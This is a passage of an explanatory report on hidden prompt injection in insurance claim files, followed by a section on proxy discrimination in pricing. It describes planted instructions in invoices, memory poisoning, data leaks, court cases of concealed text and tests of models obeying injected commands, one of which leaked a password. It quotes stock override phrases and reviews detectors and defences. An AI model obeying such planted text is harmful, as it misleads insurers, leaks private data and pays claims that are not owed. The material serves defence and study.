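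A system that recommends outcomes would also propose paying $8,000 and give a reason that fits the policy. The adjuster would then have to overrule a specific, plausible proposal, which the radiologists in the mammogram study often failed to do.

An agent with access to payments sends the $8,000 and may also write the file note that justifies it. If the shop's invoice template contains the sentence, the mistake can repeat with every invoice from that shop, and fifty such payments would total $400,000.

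An agent can also leak data. Bush and Gray describe three conditions that together make a serious leak possible: the system can reach confidential data, it reads material that outsiders control, and it can send information out. Security researchers call this combination the "lethal trifecta". A claims agent that reads medical records, accepts invoices from strangers and emails vendors meets all three conditions in its ordinary work. Bush and Gray's example from office software is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a single malicious email make the assistant send out a company's stored files and messages without any action by the user.

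A planted document can also corrupt the notes that an agent keeps between sessions and then influence unrelated work weeks later, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), which reviewed 116 papers. One attack in the survey, MINJA, planted entries in an agent's memory 98.2% of the time using queries alone. In the water-damage example, the hidden sentence might leave a note that this shop's invoices need no inspection. The first claim could then be handled correctly, and the insurer would lose money on the next one.

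### Who could plant the text

Repair shops, clinics and lawyers are often better placed than claimants to plant instructions for the model in a document. A homeowner may file one water claim in ten years and so gets one try. A repair shop or clinic sends invoices to the same insurers every week, so it can vary the wording and see which invoices go through. Lawyers who send demand letters with thick bundles of medical records have a similar opportunity.

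Hiding an instruction in a claim document can be worthwhile for a claimant even if it rarely works. Suppose the hidden sentence works one time in twenty on claims that the insurer would otherwise deny, each worth $8,000. The average gain is $400 a try, for perhaps a minute's work. A model that resists 95% of attempts is therefore still worth attacking, unless failed attempts carry a real risk of getting caught.

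A person may send in a document without knowing that it contains instructions to the model. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, identify an opponent's documents, witness statements and expert reports as ways for such instructions to reach a lawyer's AI tools, and claim files contain all of these. After a car accident, the other driver's statement could include text that biases the model against an honest claimant. An agent that asks a vendor for an estimate also reads the vendor's reply, which could contain instructions too.

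That makes blame hard to assign. A homeowner who forwards a shop's invoice has probably never looked at its text layer. Bush and Gray point out that invisible text also has legitimate uses, such as the searchable layer behind a scanned page. An insurer that finds hidden characters in a file has a reason to read them, but no reason to take any other action until it has read them.

### Hidden orders and false evidence

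Insurers have always received false evidence, and AI tools now make it easy to produce a photograph of a flooded kitchen or an invoice from a shop that does not exist. Given such a fake, the model still carries out the task the insurer gave it but gets the wrong answer because the evidence is false, and a human adjuster could fall for the same photograph. An injection changes the task itself. Printing the file removes an instruction hidden in white text but leaves the fake photograph as convincing as before.

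The two also need different checks. A phone call to the shop may expose an invented invoice. But in the water-damage example, the shop exists, the floor is ruined and $9,000 is a fair price, so the call would confirm everything on the invoice that a person can read.

Some hidden text gives the model a false fact instead of an order, such as a line stating that the plumber found a fresh break. The best figures on this come from hiring. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés in which about 1% contained hidden text. More than 90% of those insertions were invented skills, jobs or qualifications rather than instructions. By those figures, fewer than one résumé in a thousand contained an order to the software.

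Job applicants are not claimants, but someone padding a claim can also hide either an order or a fact in a document, and the fact may work better. Model makers can train a model to ignore orders in a document, but not to ignore the facts, because the model reads the document to find them.

### What happened when researchers tried it

Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, tested seven chat services through their ordinary websites. They put one of four instructions in the middle of a harmless Word document, uploaded it and asked for something routine, such as a summary. They did not disguise the instruction with formatting, and relied on people not reading every line.

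| What the planted text told the model to do | Services that obeyed, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Refuse the task and blame a fault in the file | 3 |
| Reply with an unrelated sentence | 3 |
| Send the user to a website instead | 4 |
| Describe the document as outdated and nearly useless | 5 |

Grok 3, DeepSeek R1 and Kimi obeyed all four instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed two and Perplexity one, while Claude Sonnet 4 and ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) ignored them all. The instruction obeyed most often was also the closest to the water-damage example, because it slanted the summary without replacing it. An unrelated sentence about the weather would alert an adjuster, but a summary that plays down one report would not. Each kind of instruction was tested with only one wording, so the pattern could be due to phrasing.

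In another experiment, the planted text contained instructions for Grok 3 to look for secrets in the conversation and put them into a web link. The model recommended a link containing a password that the user had typed earlier. A conversation with a claims assistant could include a diagnosis or a bank account number.

These results are a year and a half old, and the makers have since replaced most of the models. They were yes-or-no results on chat services, so they don't show how often an attack would succeed against a claims system, which would have its own instructions and safeguards. Lian and colleagues kept their wording deliberately simple and expected tailored versions to do better. Kimi's responses varied between identical tests, so one failed attempt does not prove a model is safe. Sagin judged in 2026 that newer models increasingly resist simple injections but that no system is immune.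 Bush and Gray advise companies to assume that some attempts will succeed and to limit what a compromised tool can reach (a later section covers the defences).

### Hidden text in Brazilian courts

The best-documented attempts outside a laboratory come from litigation. On 12 May 2026 a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil, fined two lawyers 10% of the value of their client's claim, about R$84,000 or $16,500. Their petition, which sought overtime, severance and other pay from an employer, included white text telling any AI to contest it only superficially and leave the documents unchallenged. The court concluded that the lawyers were targeting any AI used by the other side or by the court itself, according to Jetstream Security's *A Court Just Fined Lawyers for Prompt Injection* (2026).

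Contesting a petition is the defendant's job, so the hidden text seems aimed at the employer's lawyers. This is the court case closest to an insurance claim, because a party seeking money was instructing the payer's software to examine its case less closely. The employer never responded to the suit, so there was no defence for the hidden text to weaken. The judge imposed the fine anyway, ruling that the offence was complete once the lawyers had filed the document, and referred them to the bar.

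Accounts differ on who found the text. Jetstream Security, a vendor of AI security products, relays a Brazilian news report that Galileu, an AI tool that helps labour judges draft decisions, flagged and blocked the passage. Bush and Gray also credit the tool. Sagin says the judge noticed irregularities in the document, and adds that public documentation shows little automatic filtering in Brazil's court systems. If Galileu did catch it, the case is a rare public example of a defence working in live use, although the passage was easy to catch because it was written in capitals and had a spelling mistake.

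More cases followed within weeks. In June a judge in the state of Paraíba fined a lawyer a total of R$32,800 for hiding commands in a petition, according to PB Agora's *Advogado é multado em quase R$ 33 mil por inserir comandos ocultos* (2026). The bar in Rondônia suspended another lawyer while it investigated him, according to the news site Rondônia Dinâmica (2026). In July the CNJ (2026), the council that oversees Brazil's judiciary, concluded in a technical note that the threat was no longer hypothetical. It described the risk as inherent in models that process material from users or third parties, including attachments and file metadata. Models that take in insurance claims also fit this description.

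The Supreme Court's first case came in September. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reports that a lawyer had hidden two identical passages of more than 400 words, which argued his client's side and suggested the outcome. He admitted it and blamed his distress that lower courts had not examined his argument. Two justices voted to fine him R$3,242, and one of them said that he did not use AI in his analysis. *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026) reports that days later Justice Alexandre de Moraes fined a different lawyer R$5,000 over a hidden order to reject all commands. This lawyer denied writing it and said that he had only filed the finished document, which he had received from a colleague. A homeowner who submitted a tampered invoice could give an insurer the same explanation.

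### The Connecticut case

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself sued the company over alleged privacy violations and discrimination. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that the man's July 2026 filing contained white text in three-point type telling any AI model to agree with him. The court spotted it because the pages had too much blank space. Bush and Gray report that the judge, Walter Spader Jr., was reading the filing on paper.

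After the court warned the plaintiff about concealed text, he filed another document on the morning of the hearing, this time with a hidden greeting. *Court Sanction for Plaintiff's Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026) quotes the decision at length. The plaintiff explained that he had been auditing the court's AI systems and that the later messages were a joke. The judge did not believe him. On 6 August the judge required him to file on paper instead of electronically, but let the lawsuit continue. The court does not use AI to review filings, so the hidden text had not influenced any ruling.

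Judge Spader reasoned that a filing depends on the premise that "what the reader sees is what the filer wrote". He compared the hidden text to a private message to the judge that the other side can't answer. He noted that Connecticut's new rule on AI in court would not have helped, because it requires people to verify an AI tool's output, and this plaintiff had tampered with the input. An insurer has the same gap if its only safeguard is to check that the model's summary reads well and cites real pages. A summary of the water-damage file could pass that check and still omit the corrosion.

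### Why insurance has no such record

The hidden text changed no decision in the three best-documented cases, at Parauapebas, in Connecticut and in the Supreme Court's first case. But in all three someone got caught, often through carelessness. A single sentence hidden between two lines of a 200-page medical record would leave no suspicious blank space. The court cases show that people are trying this, but not how often it works.

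Hidden text in an insurance claim is less likely to become public than hidden text in a court filing. Reporters at 404 Media, Koebler's news site, downloaded the Connecticut filings from the court's website and found the text themselves. A court filing also has an opponent who reads it closely. Claim files are private, and often only the insurer reads a repair invoice. An insurer that discovers an injection has little reason to publicize it, and if the injection worked, the payment looks like any other.

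There may also be little to find so far. Agents were still rare in the European supervisor's survey, so few systems could have paid a claim because of a hidden sentence. That protection will weaken as insurers hand more decisions to these systems. The professional penalties in the Brazilian cases would not deter most people who send documents to insurers, since a homeowner or a repair shop has no law licence to lose. Bush and Gray note, however, that a non-lawyer's conduct may still support a claim for fraud.

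## What protects a claims system against hidden instructions?

An insurer can look for hidden text when a file arrives, screen the text before a model reads it, restrict what the model may pass on, and check each payment before sending it. In published tests, defences of these kinds often cut successful attacks to nearly zero. But almost all of these tests were done outside insurance, and several used attacks that were too easy to stop. Even the best designs can accept false information, such as "sudden burst" entered as the cause of damage.

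### Comparing the stored text with the visible page

The white sentence in the repair invoice reaches the model through a parser, the program that pulls text out of a file. A scanner can get the text in a second way as well and compare the results. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, describes a free tool that does this in four steps:

- it splits the document into blocks of stored text;
- it searches each block for wording close to a list of ten typical injection phrases, such as "ignore all previous instructions";
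- it draws the part of the page where a suspicious block sits as an image, then reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), which turns pictures of text into text;
- it reports any suspicious words that are in the file but missing from the image.

On the invoice, the file would contain the sentence, but the image would show blank paper. The comparison works however the text is hidden, whether it is white, tiny, beyond the edge of the page, or in a doctored font that draws every letter as a blank.

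PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 test documents that Murray built and in all 113 real ones he collected, mostly CVs and academic papers. It raised no alarm on six documents with visible instructions. It raised three false alarms among 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference (0.092%) and took about 68 seconds per paper on a laptop.

The tool would probably do worse on claim files. Murray found many of the real documents by searching the web for stock phrases much like those on the tool's list, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The list also covers favourable reviews and job candidates, and a request to treat water damage as sudden does not resemble anything on it. An insurer would have to write its own list, and attackers could word their instructions to avoid the phrases on it.

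*CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) is closer to insurance because its 29,322 computer-generated PDFs include invoices and receipts. Its detector uses both the words and the commands that control how they appear on the page, such as their position, size and colour. It missed 2 of 973 files with hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean ones, or 4%. A classifier that received only the extracted words caught 25% of the files with hidden instructions, because converting a PDF to plain text removes the best evidence of tampering. The test files were all single pages, and none were scans. When the hidden instructions were spelled out as acrostics, a method absent from the training data, the detector ranked the altered file above its clean version less often than chance.

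An insurer can also skip the search, discard the stored text and give the model only what OCR reads from the page image. White text then never reaches the model. But OCR makes errors, and even one misread digit makes an invoice total wrong. OCR can also pick up text that people cannot see. Murray's OCR program could read off-white letters on a white page, so his tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

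None of this stops an instruction in ordinary print. If one appeared on page 140 of a medical record, the file and the visible page would agree. In *ResumeShield*, Barach (2026) describes the attacker's concealment dilemma, in which text that escapes the scanner has to stay where a person could read it. In his tests on synthetic résumés, every instruction that evaded detection was visible. The dilemma deters attackers only if somebody reads page 140, which an adjuster working from a summary does not do.

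### Classifiers that look for instructions

The next defence is a classifier, a small model trained to label text as an injection or as harmless. The most useful test for insurers is on contracts, which, like claim files, are long and full of commands. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, ran eleven classifiers on 1,193 real contracts.

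On clean contracts, the false-alarm rate ranged from 0% for one classifier to over 90% for others. The classifiers that raised few false alarms also mostly missed the attacks. For comparison, the researchers wrote five simple search patterns for well-known injection phrases. The patterns caught 22% of the planted instructions and wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of clean contracts, and no classifier did better on both measures.

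The classifiers had mostly learned to detect a style of wording. Adding "Ignore all previous instructions" to a sentence sharply raised the score from every classifier that wasn't already scoring it near the maximum, whatever the sentence asked for. Seven of the eleven gave an instruction a lower score when it was addressed to an AI system, though that should be a warning sign. None usefully detected a sentence claiming that lawyers for both sides had already settled the question. In a claims file, the equivalent would be a line stating that an earlier adjuster had confirmed a sudden burst.

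Longer documents trigger more false alarms. Most of these classifiers read about a page at a time, and the system flags the whole document if any piece looks suspicious. If each clean piece has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a contract of 13 pieces, the median in the study, has a 12% chance of one (1 − 0.99¹³), and a medical record of 200 pieces has an 87% chance. *LongPIBench* (2026), a test on long documents, found that larger pieces generally lowered false alarms but raised the number of missed attacks.

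Large general-purpose models did much better in the contract study. Heimann and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 whether each passage contained text planted to manipulate an automated reader. It flagged none of the clean contracts and scored every attacked contract above its clean original. When the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 read everything and Opus checked only what Haiku flagged, the two models caught 90% of the attacks with no false alarms, at less than a sixth of the cost. Opus also did not flag a harmless request that AI reviewers include the contract's date, which Haiku flagged more than 80% of the time. Claim files contain many harmless requests, such as a hospital's note asking the reader to quote an account number.

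The good result may not carry over to other documents. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested newer models on web pages, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly flagged 19% to 28% of harmless pages and Opus 5.5 flagged 4% to 5%. An insurer would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own files.

### Labels and training

Some defences leave the document as it is and try to make the model ignore instructions in it. The simplest is to label the document as untrusted. Barach put each résumé between markers and told the model never to follow instructions inside them. No attack succeeded, compared with 16.7% under filtering without the markers. But his screening model was a simulation that obeyed only text outside the markers, so its design guaranteed that no attack would succeed.

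Real models are less reliable. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel and office tasks while reading material with planted instructions. Marking the untrusted text lowered the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o from 58% to 42%. In *AGENTSYS*, Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) found that marking did not help the smaller GPT-4o-mini, where 35% of attacks succeeded with it and 31% succeeded without any defence.

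Training a model to resist hidden instructions goes further than labels. Developers can reserve special markers for the operator's instructions and train the model to obey only the text they mark, or reward it for ignoring commands in the data. An insurer that rents a model usually cannot do this itself and depends on the model's maker. In *LongPIBench*, defences that worked on short inputs weakened as the researchers added harmless text around the attack, so they may protect a four-hundred-page claims file less well.

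A model can also recognise an attack and still obey it. Across fifteen models in *BrowseSafe++*, 74% of the injections that a model followed were ones the same model had flagged as attacks in a separate test. Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, compared with 2% for GPT-5.5. An insurer should therefore run detection as a separate step before the model handling the claim reads the file, and should not rely on a model that detects attacks well to protect itself.

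### Why a score of zero can mislead

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple filter, a second language model that rewrites what the agent is about to read and leaves out anything that looks like an instruction. On the AgentDojo benchmark, it cut the attack success rate from 58% to 0%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 83% to 74%. It also cut the attack success rate to about zero on two other public benchmarks, but 16% of attacks still succeeded on a fourth, Agent Security Bench.

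The researchers concluded that the benchmarks were too weak. In Agent Security Bench, the test software gave the agent the attacker's tools whether or not the agent had chosen them, then counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate without any defence fell from about 70% to 9%. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrote the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent failed the task even if it ignored the attack.

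The researchers then wrote stronger attacks, ending with one in which a language model had information about the defence and revised the attack's wording over ten rounds. The attacks' success rate against the filter rose from 0% to 30% on one group of AgentDojo tasks, while a rival filter let through 75%.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, found a similar gap between standard tests and tests with adaptive attackers. Their system reruns each step with the commands in outside documents weakened, and blocks any action that the agent no longer proposes. No attack succeeded in the standard tests. When attackers knew the defence and could keep adjusting, 6.6% of attacks succeeded on one model, compared with 29.5% to 82% for the other defences tested. A repair shop has less information than these attackers, because it learns only whether the insurer paid. But it can try again every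 week, so an insurer should give less weight to a score from a test in which the attacker never adapts.

### Keeping the reader away from the decision

One approach assumes that some hidden instructions will get past the filters meant to recognise them, and limits what they can change. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* by splitting an agent into two parts. One model reads the untrusted text and may return only numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. Another model decides what to do and never sees the text.

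In their shopping agent, the reading model gives each customer review two whole-number scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The deciding model receives the median scores instead of the review text, so a command hidden in a review cannot reach it. Attack success fell to zero for the shopping agent and for two others, which scheduled meetings and fixed software bugs.

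In the water-damage claim, the reading model would return a date, an amount and a cause from a short list (sudden burst, slow leak, storm, unclear). An ordinary program would then check the date against the policy period, deny claims for slow leaks and subtract the deductible. The hidden sentence could no longer make the system email a medical record, change the payee or leave a note vouching for the shop's future invoices.

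A hidden instruction could still make the reading model return "sudden burst". That value is on the list, so it passes every format check, and the program correctly applies the policy to a false fact and approves $8,000. A claimant who lies about the pipe gets the same result. Jacob and colleagues do not try to solve the problem of false inputs, and neither do most designs of this kind.

An insurer can reduce the risk by deciding which document may fill which field. The amount could come only from the invoice and the cause only from the plumber's report, with a separate model reading each, so the white text in the invoice could not affect the cause field. If the two documents disagree, the claim goes to an adjuster. This fails if someone has doctored the plumber's report, or if the invoice is the only evidence of what happened.

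Wen and colleagues tested a looser version, in which short-lived models read each document and return a small set of named fields to the main agent. Separation alone cut attack success on AgentDojo from 31% to 2%, but it also cut the agent's completion of ordinary tasks from 64% to 56%. Adding a check on actions and a filter reduced attack success to 0.8% and restored the agent's completion of ordinary tasks. They also showed why raw documents should stay out of the agent's working memory. In four-step tasks without a defence, an instruction succeeded 61% of the time when the agent met it at the first step and 15% when it met it at the second, because the agent reread the instruction at every later step.

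Fields in a claims record may contain free text, which can carry an attacker's instructions. Some free text is still useful, because an adjuster learns little from a label like "unclear" and a complicated injury does not fit a short list. It is safer to store this text where the adjuster can read it but the component that decides the claim cannot.

### A separate check before payment

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) adds a check at the moment of payment, run by an ordinary program rather than a language model. Before the agent starts, the system sets rules for which sources may supply each sensitive detail, such as a payee's account number. The usual choices are the user's own request, an authenticated sender the user named, or the user's protected records. When the agent tries to pay, the program looks for the account number in the allowed sources and blocks the payment if it isn't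 there. Rewording the hidden instructions makes no difference, because the program ignores everything in a document except the account number.

On a benchmark of shopping, software and everyday tasks, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded across four models, and the agents completed up to 84% as many tasks as they did without a defence. In one failed task, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. The program blocked the payment, as it would have if the bill had contained a criminal's account number.

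An insurer could apply this rule by paying only accounts that match the policyholder's record or an approved vendor list, never an account that appears only on the invoice. A person would need to confirm the account on a shop's first invoice, ideally by calling a phone number that isn't taken from the invoice.

That rule stops a diverted payment but not the $8,000 for the corroded pipe, which goes to a genuine payee but isn't owed. So the payment check also has to test whether the money is owed. It can recompute the amount, require evidence of the cause from someone other than the payee, and send claims above a set sum to an adjuster. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that amounts are hard to check by source, because the agent may calculate a figure that appears in no document.

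Controls on actions don't protect a summary either. Of the 51 attacks that still succeeded against ROPE, 23 worked entirely through what the agent told its user. He and colleagues also exclude attacks that only change written output. Yet agents made up fewer than a tenth of the uses European insurers reported, and a summary that omits the plumber's note on corrosion involves no payment tool. For summaries and other uses without agents, insurers depend mainly on cleaning the file, reading each document separately, and having adjusters open the sources.

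### What a flag means for an honest claimant

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims and 100 of them contain hidden instructions. Nobody has published the rate for claims, but *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which Bush and Gray cite, found hidden instructions in roughly one in a thousand résumés. A detector that catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the other claims would produce 95 correct flags and 0.01 × 99,900 = 999 false ones. Only about 9% of the 1,094 flags would be correct.

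The table keeps the catch rate at 95% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | Where the rate comes from | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.092% | PhantomLint on academic papers | 92 | 51% |
| 1% | The example above | 999 | 9% |
| 4% | Thienpreecha and Subramanian's synthetic PDFs | 3,996 | 2% |
| 19% | GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 on web pages, at their lowest | 18,981 | 0.5% |

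Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove about 900 wrong flags, while raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would add five correct ones.

Honest claimants can unknowingly send invisible text in the searchable layer of a scanned page, which screen readers also use to read the page aloud. If 30,000 of the claims include such a scan, a rule that flags any invisible text produces at least 30,000 flags in a search for 100 attacks. Comparing the invisible text with the visible page works much better, because the two should match. However, they will not match where the scanning software misread a faint stamp or a doctor's handwriting. Two of PhantomLint's three false alarms involved letters from outside the English alphabet, so a traveller claiming for a hospital stay abroad may be more likely to trigger one. Accessible PDFs can also contain descriptions of photographs for blind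 readers, and those words do not appear on the visible page.

False alarms would also fall on the same people repeatedly. In the contract study, up to 97% of the variation in a classifier's scores came from which contract it was reading, not from what the researchers had inserted. A clinic whose forms trigger the detector would trigger it for every patient. The sickest claimants often have the longest medical records, which give a classifier the most chances to make an error.

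Raising the detector's threshold may not help. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that wrongly blocked inputs scored so high that no threshold adjustment recovered them. A second check of a different kind is more promising. Zhang and colleagues first look for tiny or camouflaged text, then have a language model judge whether each excerpt is manipulation or a formatting accident. If such a check cleared 90% of the false flags in the example and kept 95% of the true ones, about 90 true and 100 false flags would remain, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. This assumes the two checks make different mistakes.

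Heimann and colleagues recommend that a flag alert a person instead of blocking the document, but they warn that frequent false alarms make reviewers less attentive. Reviewers who find nothing wrong in ten flags out of eleven may soon stop looking closely. An insurer can make false alarms less harmful by giving the model only the text from the page image for every claim. A flagged claim can then proceed as usual while someone reads the hidden words, so a false alarm does the claimant little or no harm. If the insurer instead held payment or opened a fraud inquiry on the flag alone, it would put more than ten honest claimants under suspicion for every attacker it caught.

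## What is proxy discrimination in insurance?

Proxy discrimination occurs when a permitted variable, such as a zip code, raises a customer's price partly because it indicates membership in a protected group. It can lead an insurer to charge different prices by race or sex even if the insurer records neither, reads every document correctly and blocks every hidden instruction. Most research on the subject concerns statistical pricing models, from the GLMs described earlier to boosted trees, rather than language models. The central result of this research holds for any model that learns average costs from past claims, including one whose inputs come from a language model that reads applications.

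### Four ideas that sound alike

The simplest case is direct use of a protected trait, as when an insurer includes sex in its pricing formula and charges a woman and a man with the same car and record different prices. Whether that is legal depends on the place and the trait. EU law bars insurers from using sex to set prices, while many other jurisdictions allow it (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, 2022).

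Other price differences reflect expected cost. A driver who covers 25,000 miles a year has more chances to crash than one who covers 5,000, so insurers charge that driver more, as US rate law allows.

Disparate impact refers to a pricing factor's effect on different groups, regardless of why the factor predicts claims. If members of one group drive more miles on average, a mileage factor raises that group's average premium, even though the formula doesn't use group membership and charges drivers with equal mileage the same.

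*Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) defines proxy discrimination as a kind of disparate impact in which a neutral-looking rule is useful to the insurer at least partly because of its link with a protected trait. In one hypothetical example, a life insurer's model charges more to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for Black Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which strongly predict certain cancers. Members are more likely than others to have a family history of these cancers, which is presumably why the model charges them more. The model is therefore using group membership as a proxy for genetic information.

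An insurer that charges members of a group more because membership predicts genetic risk is probably not using membership as a proxy for race, even though most of the people who pay more may be Black. An analyst can test this by adding a protected trait to the model and seeing whether membership still predicts claims. Membership should stop predicting claims once the model includes genetic risk, but it should predict them as well as before if the analyst adds race instead, assuming that income and access to healthcare account for any racial difference in life expectancy. A single variable can therefore be a proxy for one protected trait and merely have a disparate impact on another.

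A variable can be both a proxy and a genuine cause of cost. Lindholm and colleagues contrast native language with diabetes. Native language has little to do with claims, but in some places it closely tracks ethnicity, so in a model it serves mainly as a stand-in for ethnicity. Diabetes raises medical costs and is also more common in some ethnic groups. Banning it as a rating factor would discard useful information about cost, but using it without adjustment may also bring in ethnicity.

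### Why deleting the trait is not enough

Proxy discrimination used to be deliberate. In the mid-twentieth century, state and federal laws barred banks and insurers from discriminating by race, and many responded by refusing to serve neighbourhoods that were mainly Black, a practice known as redlining. Insurance textbooks of the 1950s stressed that it was important to find out an applicant's race. Prince and Schwarcz cite studies showing that redlining did not accurately track how risky the areas were.

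Their main argument is that a machine-learning model can discriminate by proxy without anyone intending it. In traditional statistics, an analyst starts from an idea of why some factor should affect claims. A machine-learning model starts without one, and training gives weight to anything in the data that correlates with claims. If the law removes a trait that does predict claims, the claims data still reflect that trait, so training shifts the weight to the remaining variables that carry the same information. Removing an obvious proxy, such as zip code, shifts the weight to less obvious ones. The life insurer in the example might not know that its model used the Facebook group, or it might know but not realise that the group tracked genetic risk.

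Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination "virtually inevitable", but only when the prohibited trait is what they term directly predictive, meaning that it predicts claims in a way that the permitted data available to the model cannot capture better. A gene that causes cancer is the clearest case. A trait that predicts claims for reasons nobody understands can also qualify. But if a trait predicts claims only because it is correlated with something the insurer could measure, such as whether a person finished college, collecting that data shrinks the proxy effect and makes discrimination less likely.

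This makes race a harder case than genetics. If a racial gap in car claims came entirely from mileage, traffic and road quality, and an insurer measured all three well, a proxy for race would not improve its predictions. In practice insurers measure these factors imperfectly, so some proxy effect may remain. Its size has to be estimated from data, because it can't be deduced from the argument that proxy discrimination is inevitable.

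Prince and Schwarcz offer several remedies for proxy discrimination. Lawmakers could forbid every rating factor that is not on an approved list, or allow only factors with a plausible causal link to losses. They could require firms to collect data on protected traits and report to regulators. They could also require pricing models that isolate the predictive power of the permitted variables, an approach that Lindholm and colleagues turned into a formula for insurance.

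### The mathematics of a missing trait

Let x be the permitted information about a customer, d the protected trait, and m(x,d) the customer's expected cost given both. Charging m(x,d) is the most accurate option, but it uses the trait directly.

If the insurer deletes d, it has to predict cost from x alone. The best prediction is the average cost of all customers who share that x:

u(x) = sum over d of m(x,d) × P(d given x)

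Here P(d given x) is the share of people with trait d among customers with that x. The insurer never calculates this share, but it affects u(x) through the claims data, because the average cost of a set of customers depends on who is in it. If high-mileage drivers mostly belong to a group with higher costs, the high-mileage average includes some of that group's extra cost, and every high-mileage driver pays it. Lindholm and colleagues call u(x) the unawareness price.

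Their discrimination-free price changes only the weights:

h(x) = sum over d of m(x,d) × P(d)

P(d) is the share of people with trait d among all the insurer's customers. The formula uses this same mix of people for every value of x, so x no longer serves as a proxy for the trait but still counts for its own effect on cost. Diabetes can therefore stay in the formula. Lindholm and colleagues note that Pope and Sydnor proposed essentially the same procedure in 2011, without a probabilistic justification or a correction for the total premium.

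With two groups, A and B, subtracting one price from the other gives the proxy effect:

u(x) − h(x) = [m(x,B) − m(x,A)] × [P(B given x) − P(B)]

The left-hand bracket is the extra cost of group B among people with the same x. The right-hand bracket measures how much x reveals about membership of B. If either is zero, there is no proxy effect. For example, if race adds nothing to the prediction once x is known, a strong correlation between x and race produces disparate impact but no proxy discrimination. The proxy effect can also lower a price. If the costlier group is rare among smokers, deleting the trait makes smoking look less dangerous than it is, so smokers pay less than they would under the discrimination-free price.

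### A worked example

In an invented example, a car insurer has 1,000 customers, half with low mileage (low x) and half with high mileage (high x). Group B makes up 20% of the low-mileage drivers and 60% of the high-mileage drivers. For simplicity, prices cover only expected claims.

| | Low mileage | High mileage |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, group A | $400 | $800 |
| Expected cost, group B | $600 | $1,000 |
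| Group B's share of drivers | 20% | 60% |
| Unawareness price | $440 | $920 |
| Discrimination-free price | $480 | $880 |

The unawareness prices use the mix of groups at each mileage, which gives 0.8 × $400 + 0.2 × $600 = $440 for low-mileage drivers and 0.4 × $800 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $920 for high-mileage drivers. The discrimination-free prices use the mix across all the insurer's customers. Group B has 100 low-mileage and 300 high-mileage drivers, or 40% of the total, so the prices are 0.6 × $400 + 0.4 × $600 = $480 for low mileage and 0.6 × $800 + 0.4 × $1,000 = $880 for high mileage.

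High mileage adds $400 to a driver's expected cost in either group, but the unawareness prices include $480 for it. The extra $80 is the proxy effect, which high-mileage drivers pay because many of them belong to group B.

Both methods bring in $680,000, the expected cost of all the claims. This is 500 × $440 + 500 × $920 under the unawareness prices and 500 × $480 + 500 × $880 under the discrimination-free prices. The table below shows what each group pays on average, with two extremes for comparison.

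| Pricing method | Average, group A | Average, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver pays own expected cost (uses the trait) | $533 | $900 | $367 |
| Unawareness price | $600 | $800 | $200 |
| Discrimination-free price | $613 | $780 | $167 |
| Everyone pays the same | $680 | $680 | $0 |

The gap between the groups falls only from $200 to about $167. Three quarters of group B's drivers have high mileage, compared with a third of group A's, and multiplying that difference of 5/12 by the $400 cost of high mileage gives $167. The remaining gap is disparate impact without proxy discrimination. The discrimination-free price will disappoint anyone who objects to the gap itself, and its name overstates what it achieves. If prices depend on mileage alone, the only way to close the gap is to charge everyone $680, which means ignoring mileage.

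The change also doesn't help every member of group B. It raises the price by $40 for all low-mileage drivers, 100 of whom are in group B, and cuts it by $40 for all high-mileage drivers, 200 of whom are in group A.

The total stays the same here because group B costs $200 more at both mileages, so the effects of mileage and group add up. When effects don't add up this way, the total can change. In an illustrative health insurance portfolio from Lindholm and colleagues, sex is the protected trait, and women make up 85% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers. Women in this portfolio have more claims than men. The discrimination-free formula lowers smokers' expected claims from 0.229 to 0.200 a year and raises non-smokers' from 0.176 to 0.184. The prices then cover 110.77 claims, but the portfolio had 112, so the insurer would collect about 1% too little. Lindholm and colleagues correct this by weighting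 women as 48.3% of customers instead of their actual 44.8%.

### The fairer price needs the trait

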